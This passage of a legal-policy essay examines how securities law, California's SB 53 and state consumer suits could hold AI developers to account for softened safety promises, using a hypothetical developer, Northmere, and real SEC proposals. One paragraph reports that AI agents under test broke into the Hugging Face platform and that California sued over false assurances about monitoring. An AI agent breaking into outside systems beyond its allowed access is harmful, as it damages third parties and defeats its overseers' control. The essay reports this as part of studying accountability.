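Merritt Fox and Joshua Mitts would narrow these suits considerably. In *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation*, they argue that the fall in share price on the day of a disaster is almost never a reasonable measure of how much a misstatement had inflated the price. They would usually have courts look at how the price moved when the company made the misstatement, and impose liability only if the effect appeared to reach a set threshold.

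Northmere's shares fell by $60 after the attack on the power grid, but the hidden risk had been worth only $1.80 a share when investors bought. A court using Fox and Mitts's test would start from about $1.80, and might not detect even that among ordinary daily movements of 2%. If the concealment only kept the price from falling, the price wouldn't have moved on the day the company concealed the risk. The test would protect companies from paying for bad luck, but it would also remove much of the threat meant to make developers explain themselves, because the largest legal claims over safety would come after accidents.

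### Shareholders paying shareholders

When a company pays damages to its investors, its current shareholders bear the cost, and many of them are also among the investors being paid. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of Northmere and holds 1% of the claims in a class action. If Northmere settles for $200 million, the fund's stake bears $2 million of the cost. The lawyers take a quarter of the settlement, and the fund receives 1% of the remaining $150 million, or $1.5 million, so it loses $500,000 overall. Insurance may cover part of the settlement, but shareholders pay for that too, through the company's premiums.

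Defenders of these suits reply that the purpose is to deter lying, and that deterrence doesn't depend on who receives the money. That is a fair point, but deterrence works best when the people who decided to lie bear the penalty, and executives seldom pay much of a settlement themselves. Some scholars would therefore make executives liable for amounts linked to their pay and forbid insurance against that liability.

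The circularity objection is also weaker when the company itself sold the shares, whether in a public offering or a private funding round. Anthropic was selling about $79.4 billion of stock in its November offering. If it had misled the buyers, making it return some of their money would mostly correct an overpayment, and owners who had held their shares since before the offering would bear part of the cost.

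A harder objection to answer is that the people most at risk from AI mostly can't sue. If the attack on the grid cost Northmere's shareholders $120 billion and everyone else $500 billion, Rule 10b-5 would not cover the $500 billion. Chakravorti makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's prospectus, which lists many harms to society but presents them as possible costs to Anthropic.

Securities law can also serve the public, because a company that tells investors the truth in a public filing tells everyone, and a lawsuit can bring out documents that campaigners would never see. This works when investors and the public want the same thing, such as an accurate count of safety incidents. But if a weaker policy raises profits, investors have no loss to sue over, even though the public faces more danger. Emily Strauss concludes that event-driven suits may deter some misconduct but may not be the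 best way to monitor companies that harm outsiders, which seems right for softened safety promises.

### A direct duty to give reasons

A legislature can require an explanation without involving investors. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers, private or listed, that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature was clearly not thinking of shareholders, since a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property under the statute.

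California requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. Rule 10b-5 contains no such duty to explain. According to Pao and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will require the same as California from 1 January 2027.

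The duty to justify changes has several gaps. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so a developer must decide whether dropping one of five tests counts. The statute also sets no standard for how good a justification must be. "Our competitors have not made this promise" would seem to be enough, even if the developer never responds to people who think the promise should have stayed. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The duty also covers only the framework that the statute requires, which Anthropic keeps separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

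SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so each firm commitment adds a way to be fined. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A cautious lawyer might still cut a commitment that the company isn't sure it can keep.

The statute may do more by protecting employees. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the state attorney general if they reasonably believe the developer has broken the law, and the developer may not retaliate against them. These are often the people who would know whether a published justification matched the real one.

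### When investors test the justification

Under *Macquarie*, a developer's silence alone does not violate limb (b) of Rule 10b-5. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks. Suppose that on 1 March Northmere deletes its promise to pause, and on 28 March it publishes this justification: "Our two nearest competitors are within three months of us, and neither has promised to pause." If either statement about the competitors is false, investors who trade the shares afterwards can point to it as the misstatement that a limb (b) claim requires.

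If Northmere hid only the board's motive, *Virginia Bankshares* would probably defeat her claim, but California's attorney general might have a stronger one under SB 53. That statute bans materially false or misleading statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk and about whether large developers follow their frameworks. Its text does not include the Supreme Court's limit on claims about motive. It exempts only statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and directors who knew their stated reason was not the real one could hardly claim good faith. No court seems to have decided whether the statute covers a hidden motive.

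The two laws also interact between 1 March and 28 March. California's SB 53 gives Northmere 30 days to publish, but if the company sells shares during that time while the old promise is still on its website, it risks misleading the buyers. A sensible general counsel would tell it to publish before the next sale, so antifraud law speeds up an explanation that SB 53 already requires.

The Cruise case shows how a company's mandatory reports to regulators can help investors sue. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It had to report what happened to federal and state regulators, but the public learned the full story only after California suspended its permit. According to Pao and colleagues, the court compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found the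 gaps sufficient to allege both falsity and scienter.

AI developers will soon produce many more such records. A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous staff reports about catastrophic risk. After an accident, investors could use those summaries to argue that the directors knew their public reassurances were false. Lawyers will respond partly by making documents blander, but there is a limit to how vague a company can be when it must describe an actual incident to a regulator.

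As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53, and New York's law is not yet in force. Nobody has tested what counts as an adequate justification.

### Suits over deceiving the public

States have instead used older laws against unfair business practices. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California opened an investigation and in late September served the company with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow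 its own internal policies. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

The accusation resembles the SEC's case against SolarWinds, with customers and the public in place of investors. The state does not have to show that anyone traded shares, lost money or intended to deceive. It can also ask the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, an unusual outcome in a securities suit.

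Getting documents is still difficult. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. These are allegations at the start of a case, but they suggest that even a state investigator may struggle to learn why a developer acted as it did.

Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, alleging that they suppressed internal warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) describes claims about self-harm, violence and children's data, which are very different from the risks in a safety framework. Both states' suits target false assurances, as securities suits do, and a developer could respond by giving fewer assurances. Neither suit is about a company's failure to explain a change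 of policy.

### Proposals for AI disclosure rules

The SEC could close some of these gaps by telling listed companies what to disclose. In a 2025 policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, Ilan Strauss and colleagues propose AI reports modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material and to describe each year how they manage such risks. They also propose guidance on what is material and continued enforcement against exaggerated claims. They would extend disclosure requirements to large private developers, for example by counting each investor in a special purpose vehicle separately and by limiting how much a company can raise privately before it must register.

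One proposal includes "impactful changes to safety guardrails" in its list of possible AI incidents, so it comes closer to covering a softened safety policy than most proposals do. But a company would have to report a change only if it had a meaningful effect on the business. A developer that dropped a promise to pause two years before it expected to need one could argue that the change had not yet had such an effect. Even if it had to report the change, the proposal would not clearly require it to give reasons.

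The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a more modest recommendation on 4 December 2025. It asked the agency to issue guidance under which companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do, and report how they use it and any material effects on their operations and customers. SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The recommendation is mainly about companies that use AI. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) also faults it for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks.

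The SEC's leaders were unenthusiastic. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, told the committee that investors could rely on existing rules, which already require companies to disclose what is material. Hester Peirce worried that asking about board oversight would nudge companies into setting up unnecessary committees. Her worry is reasonable, since a committee that exists only to appear in an annual report would mislead investors more than having none. Atkins repeated his argument in March 2026, saying in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* that a new disclosure item for each new technology would produce "a morass of information" that obscures more than it reveals. Anthropic's five hours of risk factors lend this some support, although the company wrote them under the existing rules.

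SEC staff are still looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, the agency's head of enforcement says in Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. But this warning is more about products and operations than about safety promises.

SEC rules already contain a better model for explaining a change. A listed company that replaces its auditor must disclose certain disagreements with the departing auditor, ask that auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and file the letter publicly. A similar rule for AI could require a developer that weakens its framework to publish its reasons alongside a letter from an outside evaluator who had seen the internal debate. Neither the policy brief nor the committee proposed this, and Atkins opposes prescriptive rules of this kind. Under his approach, the developer's own lawyers decide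 whether a weakened safety policy is material enough to disclose, unless the SEC or a court later disagrees.
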